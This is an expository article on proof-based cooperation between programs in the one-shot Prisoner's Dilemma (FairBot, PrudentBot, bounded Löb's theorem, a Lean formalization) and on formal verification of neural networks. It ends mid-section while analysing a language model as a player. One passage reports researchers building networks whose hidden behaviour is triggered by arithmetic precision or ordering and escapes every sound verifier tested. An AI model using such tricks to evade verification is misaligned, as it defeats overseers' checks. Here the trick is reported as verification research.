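# Proof-based cooperation and the formal verification of trained neural networks

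## Cooperation by proof between programs that read each other's code

Open-source game theory studies games whose players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before acting. Its best-known result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two self-interested players normally leave each other worse off than necessary. Two programs can avoid that outcome if each cooperates upon finding a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. This works even if they meet only once and nobody enforces an agreement. The programs in these theorems are a few lines long and were written for the purpose. Most AI systems now in use are trained neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers set by an automatic procedure. Researchers in a separate field, neural network verification, try to prove facts about such networks. Whether cooperation by proof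 could extend to a trained network depends on what would have to be proved about it and how much of that can be proved today.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with readable code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose, each without seeing the other's choice, between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). These are the payoffs that Oesterheld (2022) uses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, with player 1's points first:

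| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 plays D | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So both players defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. The one-shot version has no later round in which to punish a defector.

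In this version of the game, each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns C or D, and the players collect points from the same table. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium, a concept due to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, if neither player could gain by changing only their own program. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that they are no longer the only one, because changing one player's program may change what the opponent's program does.

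The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code matches its own character for character and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots earn 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

CliqueBot is brittle, though. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each came up with the idea in the 1980s, Howard in the programming language BASIC and McAfee as a formula of recursion theory. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that these two programs would have defected against each other, even though they carry out the same idea. A list of approved opponents helps a little, but somebody has to anticipate every acceptable program. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but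 if both programs try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) proposed FairBot, a program whose choice depends on what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent is written. FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if and only if it finds a proof that X cooperates with FairBot. They credit the central result about FairBot to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express facts about programs because one can encode source code as a number and a program's run as a chain of calculations. FairBot's definition can refer to FairBot's own code because programmers have long known how to write programs that reproduce their own text.

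What happens when FairBot meets FairBot? Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and the definition alone seems to leave room for either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, and stating it takes two pieces of notation. "PA ⊢ φ" means that a PA proof of the sentence φ exists. "□φ" is a sentence inside PA which asserts the same thing, namely that some number encodes a valid PA proof of φ. Because □φ is itself a sentence of arithmetic, it can appear as a line in PA's own proofs. Löb's theorem is then:

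If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In other words, whenever PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it also proves φ. This may seem odd, because everything PA proves about the whole numbers is true, so the sentence □φ → φ is true for every φ. Yet PA proves this sentence only for those φ that it also proves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* entry traces Löb's theorem to a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences equivalent to the claim that they are themselves provable. The theorem implies that PA proves every such sentence. "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is such a sentence, because FairBot cooperates with itself if and only if a proof exists that it does. PA therefore proves it, so two identical FairBots cooperate.

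Barasz and colleagues call it a logical accident that the two programs are identical, and they give a longer argument for two FairBots with different source code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". The argument, which they call a Löbian circle, has five lines, each a theorem of PA.

1. (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A). This comes from reading the two programs. FairBot₂ returns C if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and A says that its opponent does. So if A is provable, B is true. The other half is the same with the names exchanged.
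2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from line 1 by ordinary logic. If both sentences are provable, both are true.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). From a proof of "A and B" one obtains a proof of A and a proof of B by adding a step to each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). Chain line 3 to line 2.
5. A ∧ B. Line 4 has the form □φ → φ with "A and B" in the place of φ, so Löb's theorem applies.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot searches through PA proofs, finds the one it needs, and returns C. The argument uses nothing about the programs beyond line 1, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that both systems can prove everything provable in some common system strong enough for the argument.

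### Why the regress does not arise

Most people who see this problem predict defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) gave about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version with a limit on proof length, and report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that around 95% expected the search to find no proof. The usual reasoning is that a proof of cooperation would have to show that FairBot proves that FairBot proves, and so on without end, which no finite proof could do.

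The actual proof avoids the nesting with one self-referential sentence. Write M for "both programs cooperate". A standard lemma of Gödel's gives a sentence Ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then M", or Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → M). Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then PA can also prove that Ψ has a proof, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. PA derives M from Ψ and □Ψ together, so if Ψ is provable, M is provable. Only the next step uses a fact about the two programs: by line 4 of the circle, if M is provable, M is true. So if Ψ is provable, M is true. That is equivalent to Ψ, so PA has proved Ψ. Since Ψ is provable, M follows.

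The proof does not require writing out one program's reasoning inside the other's. Critch and colleagues concede that readers may find it unsatisfying, because Ψ is an abstract object with no obvious connection to what the agents are doing, and they ask whether a more illuminating proof exists.

Löb's theorem leads two copies of a program to take whichever action the program attaches to finding a proof, so the result does not show that transparent programs generally tend to cooperate. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Although this program sounds friendlier than FairBot, two copies of it defect against each other when the limit on proof length is generous enough, by the same theorem with C and D exchanged.

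### What FairBot's safety depends on

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, then X does cooperate, so FairBot is unexploitable. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium, because no program can get the 4 points for exploiting FairBot, and the next-highest payoff is the 3 points they already get by cooperating with each other.

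The protection is only as good as the proof system. It has a price as well, because a cooperative opponent whose cooperation admits no proof gets nothing for it. Critch and colleagues speak of rewarding "legible" cooperation, and remark that a program made of "spaghetti code" which FairBot could not analyse would go unrewarded however well it meant to behave. (FairBot as defined here searches through proofs of any length and so might never stop. A program one could run needs a proof budget, a greatest length k for the proofs it considers, and then the length of the cooperation proof starts to matter.)

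### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that cooperates with everyone, though it could score 4 points instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault. They give the example of a cold virus that "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse. People don't feel obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends.

PrudentBot is their repair. It cooperates with X if and only if two proofs exist:

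- a proof in PA that X cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

The second obligation rules out cooperation with CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that, in the family of agents they study, an agent that consults only proofs about how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, also provably cooperates with CooperateBot. An agent in this family therefore needs some test involving a third program to exclude CooperateBot while provably cooperating with FairBot.

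PA+1 is PA with an added axiom stating that PA is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. The second proof needs this axiom, for example, when the opponent is FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that a certain sentence is unprovable in PA. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so any claim that a sentence is unprovable in PA implies that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. In PA+1, the added axiom implies that PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, because PA already proves that DefectBot defects. FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation therefore fails, and FairBot defects.

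By the same reasoning, PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PA can confirm that this PA+1 proof exists, so the second requirement is satisfied when PrudentBot meets FairBot or another PrudentBot, leaving only the Löbian circle from before. If PrudentBot searched for both proofs in plain PA, it could no longer cooperate with itself.

### How far the result reaches

Oesterheld shows that proof-based agents can also cooperate with a program that uses no proofs, so cooperation depends less than one would think on both players using the same method. With a small probability ε, this program simply cooperates. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program on its own code and copies the result. The small chance of cooperating outright stops mutual simulation from running forever. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulator will, and the simulator copies FairBot's cooperation,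 so by Löb's theorem both cooperate. PrudentBot has to be modified first, because it requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the simulator occasionally cooperates even then. CliqueBot does not reach mutual cooperation with any of these programs.

When asking whether these results mean that intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet". They call the setup "notably artificial" because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and because even versions with a limit on proof length might need "intractably long computations". In their view, the theorems show that such cooperation is possible but leave open whether it is practical. Every opponent in these theorems is also a program whose author wrote its decision rule in a form that anyone can read, a restriction that Barasz and colleagues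 had less reason to dwell on in 2014.

### Trained networks, specifications and verifiers

A neural network is a program too. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes one as a graph of simple operations on real numbers. Its first example is f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which computes 2x + 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. The shape of the graph, called the network's architecture, determines which operations occur and in what order, and the code for it is short. The constants, here 2 and 1, are the weights. Training is an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Real networks repeat the same kinds of operations over many layers and have anywhere from thousands to many billions of weights.

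So a network's "source code" consists almost entirely of weights. Duclaux and colleagues explicitly count model weights among the things that may serve as a program in the game. But line 1 of the Löbian circle came from reading FairBot's code, where a visible branch returns C once the search succeeds. A cooperating network and a defecting one can have identical architecture code and differ only in their weights, so a proof about what a network does has to be about the arithmetic its weights produce.

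The usual way to learn what a network does is to test it, but tests cover only the inputs tried. Take f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) again, and the claim that its output lies between 1 and 3 for every x between 0 and 1. Trying x = 0, 0.5 and 1 gives 1, 2 and 3, which agrees with the claim but leaves infinitely many inputs unchecked. A proof covers them all: if x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 3, and since that is never negative, taking the maximum with 0 changes nothing. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that tests can reveal bugs but never rule them out. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception: if a function has finitely many inputs, trying all of them is a proof. This rarely helps with networks, because they usually have too many possible inputs to try. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take more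 than 10^1800 forms.

The claim about f was a small specification. In general, a specification consists of a condition Φ on inputs and a condition Ψ on outputs, and a network N meets it if, for every input x, Φ(x) implies Ψ(N(x)) (*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, 2026). The most common example is local robustness. For an image that the network classifies as a 7, Φ holds for all images whose pixels differ from it by at most some small ε, and Ψ requires that the answer is still 7. In the field's annual competition, each problem consists of a network, a specification of this kind and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

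Local robustness is a modest property. It would be better to prove that the network recognises sevens. Albarghouthi explains that nobody does this because there is no mathematical definition of a correctly recognised cat or a correct translation from English to Hindi, which is why people train networks for such tasks. We can still specify particular properties that a good network should have.

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to prove that the network meets it, or to find a counterexample, an input that breaks it. It may also answer "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the two standard virtues. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true". It is complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. (Some authors ask more of completeness, namely a proof or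 a counterexample in finite time for every network.)

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues observe that a search for counterexamples is complete if it reports "true" whenever it finds none. Such a search is just testing, and it is complete only because it never withholds "true" from a property that holds.

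Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) at two separate nodes and subtracts one result from the other. The output is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, a verifier that tracks only the range of each node calculates that both values lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. This range is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.5, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the property holds.

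If an incomplete verifier replaced FairBot's proof search, FairBot would sometimes find no proof and defect where a better verifier would have led it to cooperate. An opponent that cooperates only with cooperators would then defect too, and each side would get 1 point instead of 3. An unsound verifier would let FairBot cooperate with a defector and get 0 points, so FairBot's guarantee against being exploited depends only on the verifier's soundness.

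Soundness in this field is also limited by rounding, which doesn't affect the theorems about PA. Verifiers prove properties of the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round those numbers. In single precision, a common number format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0, while in double precision it comes out as 1. The order in which a chip adds up a long sum can also change the result. Szász and colleagues exploited this by building networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular order or precision of arithmetic triggers. Every verifier they tested, including those proved sound for the idealised network, failed to bound what these networks did when they ran. Two players could therefore exchange weights without error and still not know which function the other's hardware will compute.

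## Agents with a limited proof length, and their formalization in Lean

A FairBot with a proof-length limit k defects if it finds no proof of up to k symbols that its opponent cooperates. The unbounded theorem does not cover this program, because the proof of cooperation it guarantees might be longer than k symbols. Raising k might not solve this, because k is part of FairBot's code, so changing it changes both the program and the sentence to be proved.

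Barasz and colleagues amended their paper in 2021 to say that nobody had yet proved bounded versions of its results. That was fair for the whole family of agents they study, but Andrew Critch had already proved a bounded result for FairBot in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

### Provability within a budget

The notation □{n} φ stands for the sentence "some proof of φ has at most n symbols". This claim is finite, unlike plain provability, so a computer could settle it by checking every string of up to n symbols.

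The budget can decide the outcome even in trivial matches. Critch and colleagues give the example of CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. With a budget of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot and loses, because DefectBot's defection is obvious but no formal proof of it fits in 10 characters. With a budget of a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, the proof fits easily and CupodBot defects.

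Reasoning with □{n} also requires keeping track of proof lengths, which ordinary provability logic ignores. Writing the number k into a proof takes about log k symbols. If φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, the agents' proof system S can prove that it does, and this second proof has length e(ℓ). Critch calls e the proof expansion function. Critch and colleagues assume that e(ℓ) is at most a constant times ℓ, since realistic proof systems allow checking in linear time.

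### The bounded theorem and its proof

Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be an increasing computable function that grows fast enough, in a sense explained below. Suppose that for some k₁

⊢ for all k > k₁: □{f(k)} p(k) → p(k).

Then there is a number k₂ such that

⊢ for all k > k₂: p(k).

The hypothesis is the same as in Löb's theorem, except that the box limits the length of the proof. The theorem is called "parametric" because a single proof covers all large k. For two copies of FairBot, p(k) is the statement "FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy", and f(k) is k. The hypothesis follows from the code, because if a proof within k symbols exists, the search finds it and the program returns C. So two copies cooperate at every budget above k₂.

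Setting f(k) = k is enough for FairBot, but some agents need a smaller f that leaves them a few spare characters. Critch and colleagues also study CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Turning a proof of mutual cooperation into a proof of this conditional takes a fixed number c of extra characters. They therefore set f(k) = k/2, rounded down, and k₁ = 2c. A proof that fills half the budget then leaves room for the conversion, so two CIMCICs cooperate.

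The proof of the theorem follows the proof of the unbounded version but also tracks proof lengths. It uses a smaller length limit g(k), chosen so that it grows faster than log k while g(k) and e(g(k)) together stay well below f(k).

1. Construct a sentence Ψ(k) that S proves equivalent to "if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
2. Suppose Ψ(k) does have such a proof. S can confirm this in e(g(k)) symbols.
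3. Join the proof of Ψ(k), the confirmation and the equivalence from line 1. The result is a proof of p(k), of length g(k) + e(g(k)) plus some multiple of log k for writing out k. For large k this is less than f(k).
4. So p(k) has a proof within f(k) symbols, and by the theorem's hypothesis p(k) is true. Lines 2 to 4 have derived p(k) from the assumption that Ψ(k) has a proof within g(k), which is what Ψ(k) asserts. S has therefore proved Ψ(k) for all large k, in one general proof of some fixed length N.
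5. Substituting a particular k into this general proof gives a proof of Ψ(k) of length N plus a multiple of log k. Since g outgrows log k, that is below g(k) once k is large. So Ψ(k) has a proof within g(k) symbols, S can verify as much, and p(k) follows.

Lines 3 and 5 pull in opposite directions, and the growth condition on f gives them room. The budget f(k) has to outgrow e(c log k) for every constant c. If e is linear, it is enough that f outgrows every multiple of log k. (Critch and colleagues write the condition as f(k) > c log k for *some* positive c, which is too weak if taken literally. With a small enough c, f(k) would be less than the number of symbols in p(k) itself, no proof could fit, and the hypothesis would hold trivially even for a false p. Their own applications use k and k/2, so this does no damage.)

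The theorem also yields one general proof, so the proof for a particular k has a fixed length plus roughly log k symbols. The proof FairBot needs therefore grows much more slowly than its limit on proof length.

### Fair agents and the budget formula

Two copies with the same budget are a narrow case. If one FairBot has budget m and the other has a vastly larger budget n, writing down the second program's code might take more than m symbols. Critch's remedy, summarised in his blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, is to search for proofs up to length k + G(ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the counterpart's code, G is an increasing function, and G(ℓ) is small.

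The fairness condition for an agent A, whose version with parameter k is Aₖ, is then

⊢ for all k and all programs X: □{k + G(ℓ)} (X cooperates with Aₖ) → Aₖ cooperates with X,

with ℓ the length of X. In words, S proves that whenever a proof within budget shows X cooperating with Aₖ, Aₖ cooperates in return. The condition runs in one direction only. CooperateBot satisfies it trivially, although anyone can exploit CooperateBot. PrudentBot fails it, because it defects against CooperateBot in spite of an easy proof that CooperateBot cooperates. FairBot satisfies it and also never cooperates without a proof, and its safety comes from this second property. The condition must also be provable and not merely true. For a program of a few lines, reading the code supplies the proof.

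Under Critch's cooperation theorem, if A and B both satisfy the fairness condition, and G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ) for a function f that grows as the bounded Löb theorem requires, then there is a threshold r such that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate for all m and n above r. The agents can have different authors and budgets, and neither needs to resemble FairBot beyond satisfying the fairness condition.

The code of Bₙ contains the number n, which takes about log n binary digits, so ℓ is at least about log n and 2^ℓ is at least about n. The condition therefore gives Aₘ at least the budget f(n) that the Löb argument needs. The condition is still mild. Since f only has to outgrow log k, f(2^ℓ) only has to outgrow ℓ, so the required budget need grow only slightly faster than the length of the counterpart's code. For example, if f(k) = log k · log log k, then G(ℓ) must exceed 6ℓ log ℓ, which is about 60,000 symbols for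 a counterpart of 1,000 symbols.

This formula is from the 2016 preprint. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019), presents the same pair of theorems. Critch and colleagues restate the journal's bounded Löb theorem with a growth condition on f that again depends on e, but they describe fairness only roughly and do not repeat the condition on G. The growth rate follows from the condition on f, so it is better supported than the factor 6, which is best treated as a detail of the preprint.

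The near-linear growth also depends on e being linear, which now looks less certain. Duclaux and colleagues derived an upper bound on the proof length needed for confirmation in a concrete proof system, and it is a polynomial of degree 16. With this polynomial, Critch's formula requires G(ℓ) to grow faster than ℓ^16, which is 10^48 for the same 1,000-symbol counterpart. The bound comes from one proof, and nobody has shown that confirmation actually needs proofs that long. But the modest budget above is so far an expectation about well-designed proof systems, and the bound proved for this one is far larger.

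These results do not require the agents to be deterministic. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with probability q once it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two copies play each other, each fails to cooperate with probability at most 1 − q, so both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 98% for q = 0.99.

### The length of a proof and the cost of finding it

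A budget limits how long a proof may be, but the agents in these theorems would still take hopelessly long to search for one. Critch and colleagues' agents try all strings in alphabetical order and pass each to a proof checker. The sample code uses Python's 100 printable characters, so there are 100^L strings of length L. An agent might have to check about 10^100 strings before it reaches a proof of just 50 characters.

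They call this "terribly inefficient" and point out that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If the first string an agent tries happens to be the cooperation proof, they estimate the search would take "a tiny fraction of a second". So one party could find the proof once, by any method, and hand it over as a certificate. The recipient can check it in time roughly proportional to its length and doesn't have to trust the sender, since the checker rejects a bad proof.

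The program must still include the rest of the search, even if that code never runs, because the fairness condition requires cooperation whenever any proof within the length limit exists. A program that checked only one string would not meet this condition, and the Löb argument, which assumes it, would no longer apply. Certificates also don't shorten the search when the opponent defects, since no valid certificate of cooperation exists and FairBot must check all the remaining strings before it may defect. A practical program would stop at some time limit, but its author would then need a different fairness condition, restricted to proofs the program is sure to reach.

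Oesterheld argued that mutual simulation takes less computation than proof. With a 1% chance of cooperating outright at each step, two of his simulating programs go through about 100 nested runs on average. Critch and colleagues reply that proof can be more efficient if the search prioritizes hypotheses that would collapse the loop of each agent reasoning about the other. One self-referential proof then replaces the chain of simulations. This is true of checking a proof, but their example starts with the proof already found, and they report no running times. They also expect the proof to be harder to prepare in advance the more the two implementations may differ. They conjecture that two FairBots can reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary present-day computer, but list this as an open problem.

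### What the Lean formalization settled

Lean 4 is a proof assistant, a language for writing definitions and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step. In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues published a Lean formalization of games between agents with proof budgets, to their knowledge the first. The agents still do not run their proof searches, which the paper calls computationally impractical. Instead, the theorems establish what each search would find.

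Earlier papers listed the properties the proof system should have but did not specify one. Duclaux and colleagues use a specific system, S, which consists of Peano Arithmetic with two extra constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one of the constants is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, counted so that a proof is always at least as long as the sentence it proves.

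With the system fixed, they could prove a bound on how long a proof must be to confirm another proof, which Critch and colleagues had assumed in a line of an appendix. Proving it took 96,000 of the project's roughly 159,000 lines. The degree-16 polynomial bound is still good enough for two copies of FairBot, because the Löb argument only requires confirming proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any power of log k eventually falls below k. If the polynomial is simply x^16, then (log k)^16 stays above k until k reaches about 10^32. Two FairBots may well cooperate at far smaller budgets, but this argument does not prove it.

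Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, had raised a more basic worry, that the threshold might not be an ordinary natural number. The axioms of PA also hold in "non-standard" structures, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number, and no agent reasoning in PA can rule these structures out. If the threshold were one of those elements, no budget anyone could run would be large enough. Duclaux and colleagues' form of the theorem answers this objection because it asserts, from outside S, that the threshold is an ordinary natural number, though their method shows that such a number exists without computing it.

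Language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code over about two months, with commits on 23 days. The human authors designed the definitions, the theorem statements and the overall structure. The Lean kernel checks every proof, so the proofs' correctness doesn't depend on who or what wrote them. A reader still has to check that the definitions mean what they should, and the authors narrow this down to ten definitions that about 11,000 theorems and lemmas depend on.

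The main library has eight programs, and FairBot appears in it as DupocBot. These are its results when both sides have the same, sufficiently large budget:

| FairBot's opponent | How the opponent decides | FairBot plays | Opponent plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always cooperates | C | C |
| DefectBot | always defects | D | D |
| TitForTatBot | runs FairBot against CooperateBot and copies the result | C | C |
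| OBot | cooperates only if FairBot cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | D | D |
| FairBot | cooperates on a proof of cooperation | C | C |
| CupodBot | defects on a proof of defection | D | C |
| DBot | runs FairBot against DefectBot and does the opposite | open | C |
| EBot | defects if FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, otherwise cooperates if FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot | open | C |

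(EBot has a further test, which it never reaches against FairBot.)

The result of FairBot against CupodBot had been an open problem. Exchanging C and D throughout FairBot's code gives CupodBot, and Critch and colleagues had conjectured that FairBot defects while CupodBot cooperates. They explained that this symmetry alone would not prove the conjecture, because the exchange leaves the proof checker unchanged, so a proof about one program need not turn into an equally short proof about the other.

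Duclaux and colleagues designed S to remove this obstacle. Exchanging the two action constants throughout a proof in S gives another valid proof of the same length, because the logical steps stay valid and the axiom about the constants turns into its mirror image, which is also an axiom. Sentences refer to programs by number, so the researchers also had to devise names for programs that turn into the mirror program's name under the exchange. FairBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that FairBot defects. These two sentences are mirror images, so both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates while CupodBot defected, which is impossible in a sound system. So both searches fail at every proof-length limit, and each program takes its default action, which is to defect for FairBot and to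 cooperate for CupodBot.

The argument holds for S, which has the symmetry by design. It would not hold as it stands in a proof system that fixes C as 0 and D as 1.

The formalization also exposed a mistake in an exercise by Critch and colleagues about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They gave mutual cooperation as the answer for DIMCID against CooperateBot, but DIMCID defects against every opponent once its proof budget is large enough. If there were a short proof that DIMCID defects, there would also be a short proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because a conditional with a false first half is true. DIMCID would find that proof and defect. Since a short proof of its defection would make DIMCID defect, the bounded Löb theorem implies that it does defect.

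### When a search fails

FairBot's results against DBot and EBot are open. DBot cooperates with FairBot because FairBot defects against DefectBot, which it does because its proof search fails. To cooperate with DBot, FairBot therefore needs to prove, within its budget k, that a search with budget k fails, and this obstacle is unrelated to Löb's theorem.

The failure of a proof search is a finite fact, but S cannot always certify it within the budget of that search. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a small program, AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against its own copy. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. The sentence "AntiBot defects against its copy" is therefore true only because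 the search failed, and it has no proof within k symbols. If S could always certify a failed search within the budget of that search, it would have such a proof.

Unlike AntiBot, DBot is not designed to defeat its own search, so the certificate that FairBot needs might still fit. Whether it does depends on how briefly S can prove Con(n), the sentence "no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If S had a contradiction of a little under k symbols, a few more lines would turn it into a proof of anything, including "DefectBot cooperates", and FairBot's search against DefectBot would succeed. A proof that this search fails is therefore nearly a proof of Con(k). More precisely, Duclaux and colleagues show that if FairBot's proof about DBot fits within k symbols, then S proves Con(k − O(log k)) in k + O(log² k) symbols, where the O terms are small corrections.

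S proves Con(n) for every particular n, because a proof in S can in principle check all the short proofs one by one. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem. If no short enough proof exists, FairBot defects against DBot and EBot while they cooperate. If a proof that these searches fail fits the budget, all three programs cooperate in those matches.

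In a larger library of twelve programs, the formalization proves the outcome of 69 of the 78 pairings. The other nine depend on searches of this kind, and for each, Lean has checked what follows if the needed proof fits within the length limit and if it doesn't.

This causes the most trouble for PrudentBot. Without budgets, it could move to PA+1 to confirm that FairBot defects against DefectBot. With budgets, in the paper's words, there is "no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". The paper constructs the bounded PrudentBot that Critch and colleagues had asked for. This PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, as intended. Against FairBot or a copy of itself, it reaches mutual cooperation if the certificate of the failed search fits within k, and mutual defection otherwise.

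## A language model in place of the program: what would have to be proved

The programs in the Lean library are a few lines long. Suppose FairBot's opponent is an open-weight language model with about 70 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama-2-70B. Its prompt contains the counterpart's source code and a fixed question. The model cooperates if the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer is "cooperate", and otherwise it defects. The weights are 8-bit integers, all arithmetic is exact, and the model always outputs its highest-scoring token, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. The source code FairBot receives consists of the weights, the architecture code, and the few lines that build the prompt and read the answer.

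No published work seems to analyse this match. The analysis below applies the definitions behind the theorems to it. Any figure without a named source is a rough estimate based on the model's size.

### Three statements about the model

- *Given FairBot's code, the model cooperates.* FairBot needs a proof of this one-input statement and of nothing else.
- *The model satisfies the fairness condition.* If a proof within budget shows a counterpart cooperating with the model, the model cooperates in return. Anyone who wants Löbian cooperation with the model needs a proof of this.
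- *For every counterpart X, if the model cooperates with X, then X cooperates with the model.* This is unexploitability, and the model's owner needs it to avoid ending up with 0 points.

CooperateBot satisfies the one-input statement and the fairness condition but is exploitable. DefectBot is unexploitable but satisfies neither. A trained model might cooperate with FairBot and still be exploitable and fail the fairness condition, for example if it cooperates with any code that contains the word "proof".

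### A proof by writing out the computation

The one-input statement is about a single finite calculation. Duclaux and colleagues remark that a successful simulation is a concrete proof of what the simulated program does. An execution trace is such a proof written out. Each line gives one operation, its inputs and its result, and the last lines compare the scores of the possible tokens. PA can prove every line, so if the model cooperates with FairBot, PA proves that it does.

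The trace would be very long. The model uses each weight about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, so if FairBot's code and the question take 1,000 tokens, it performs about 1.4 × 10^14 operations. The steps that compare tokens with each other add only about one per cent at this length. At 100 symbols per line, the trace has about 1.4 × 10^16 symbols, or 14 petabytes, which is about 200,000 times the size of the weights. The 100 symbols assume a proof system that allows abbreviations, and one without them could need far more.

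A FairBot whose budget exceeds this length cooperates. The model's answer doesn't depend on whether FairBot finds a proof, so there is no circularity and Löb's theorem isn't needed. FairBot could even run the model instead of searching for a proof. The run would take seconds on suitable hardware, and it would end because the model doesn't simulate FairBot in return.

This protects FairBot but not the model's owner. Somebody could submit a copy of FairBot with a small change in its proof checker that makes it reject every proof and therefore always defect. If the model fails to detect the change, it cooperates and gets 0 points. The trace for the real FairBot does not cover this case.

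A plain network is also easier for PrudentBot to check than FairBot is. PrudentBot's second check, that the opponent defects against DefectBot, leads to the consistency problem described above when the opponent is FairBot. When the opponent is the model, the check requires a proof that a second trace, on a prompt containing DefectBot's code, ends in an answer other than "cooperate". PA can prove this without any extra axiom. So a PrudentBot with a large enough budget cooperates with the model if the model cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. However, the check covers only one way of writing DefectBot, and the same model might cooperate with a version that has a friendly comment in its code.

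### When both sides wait for proofs

The owner could make the model more careful by having it wait for a proof as well. Suppose its program goes through candidate proofs, starting with any certificate it receives. The program gives the network each candidate as text, along with the counterpart's code, and cooperates as soon as the network accepts one.

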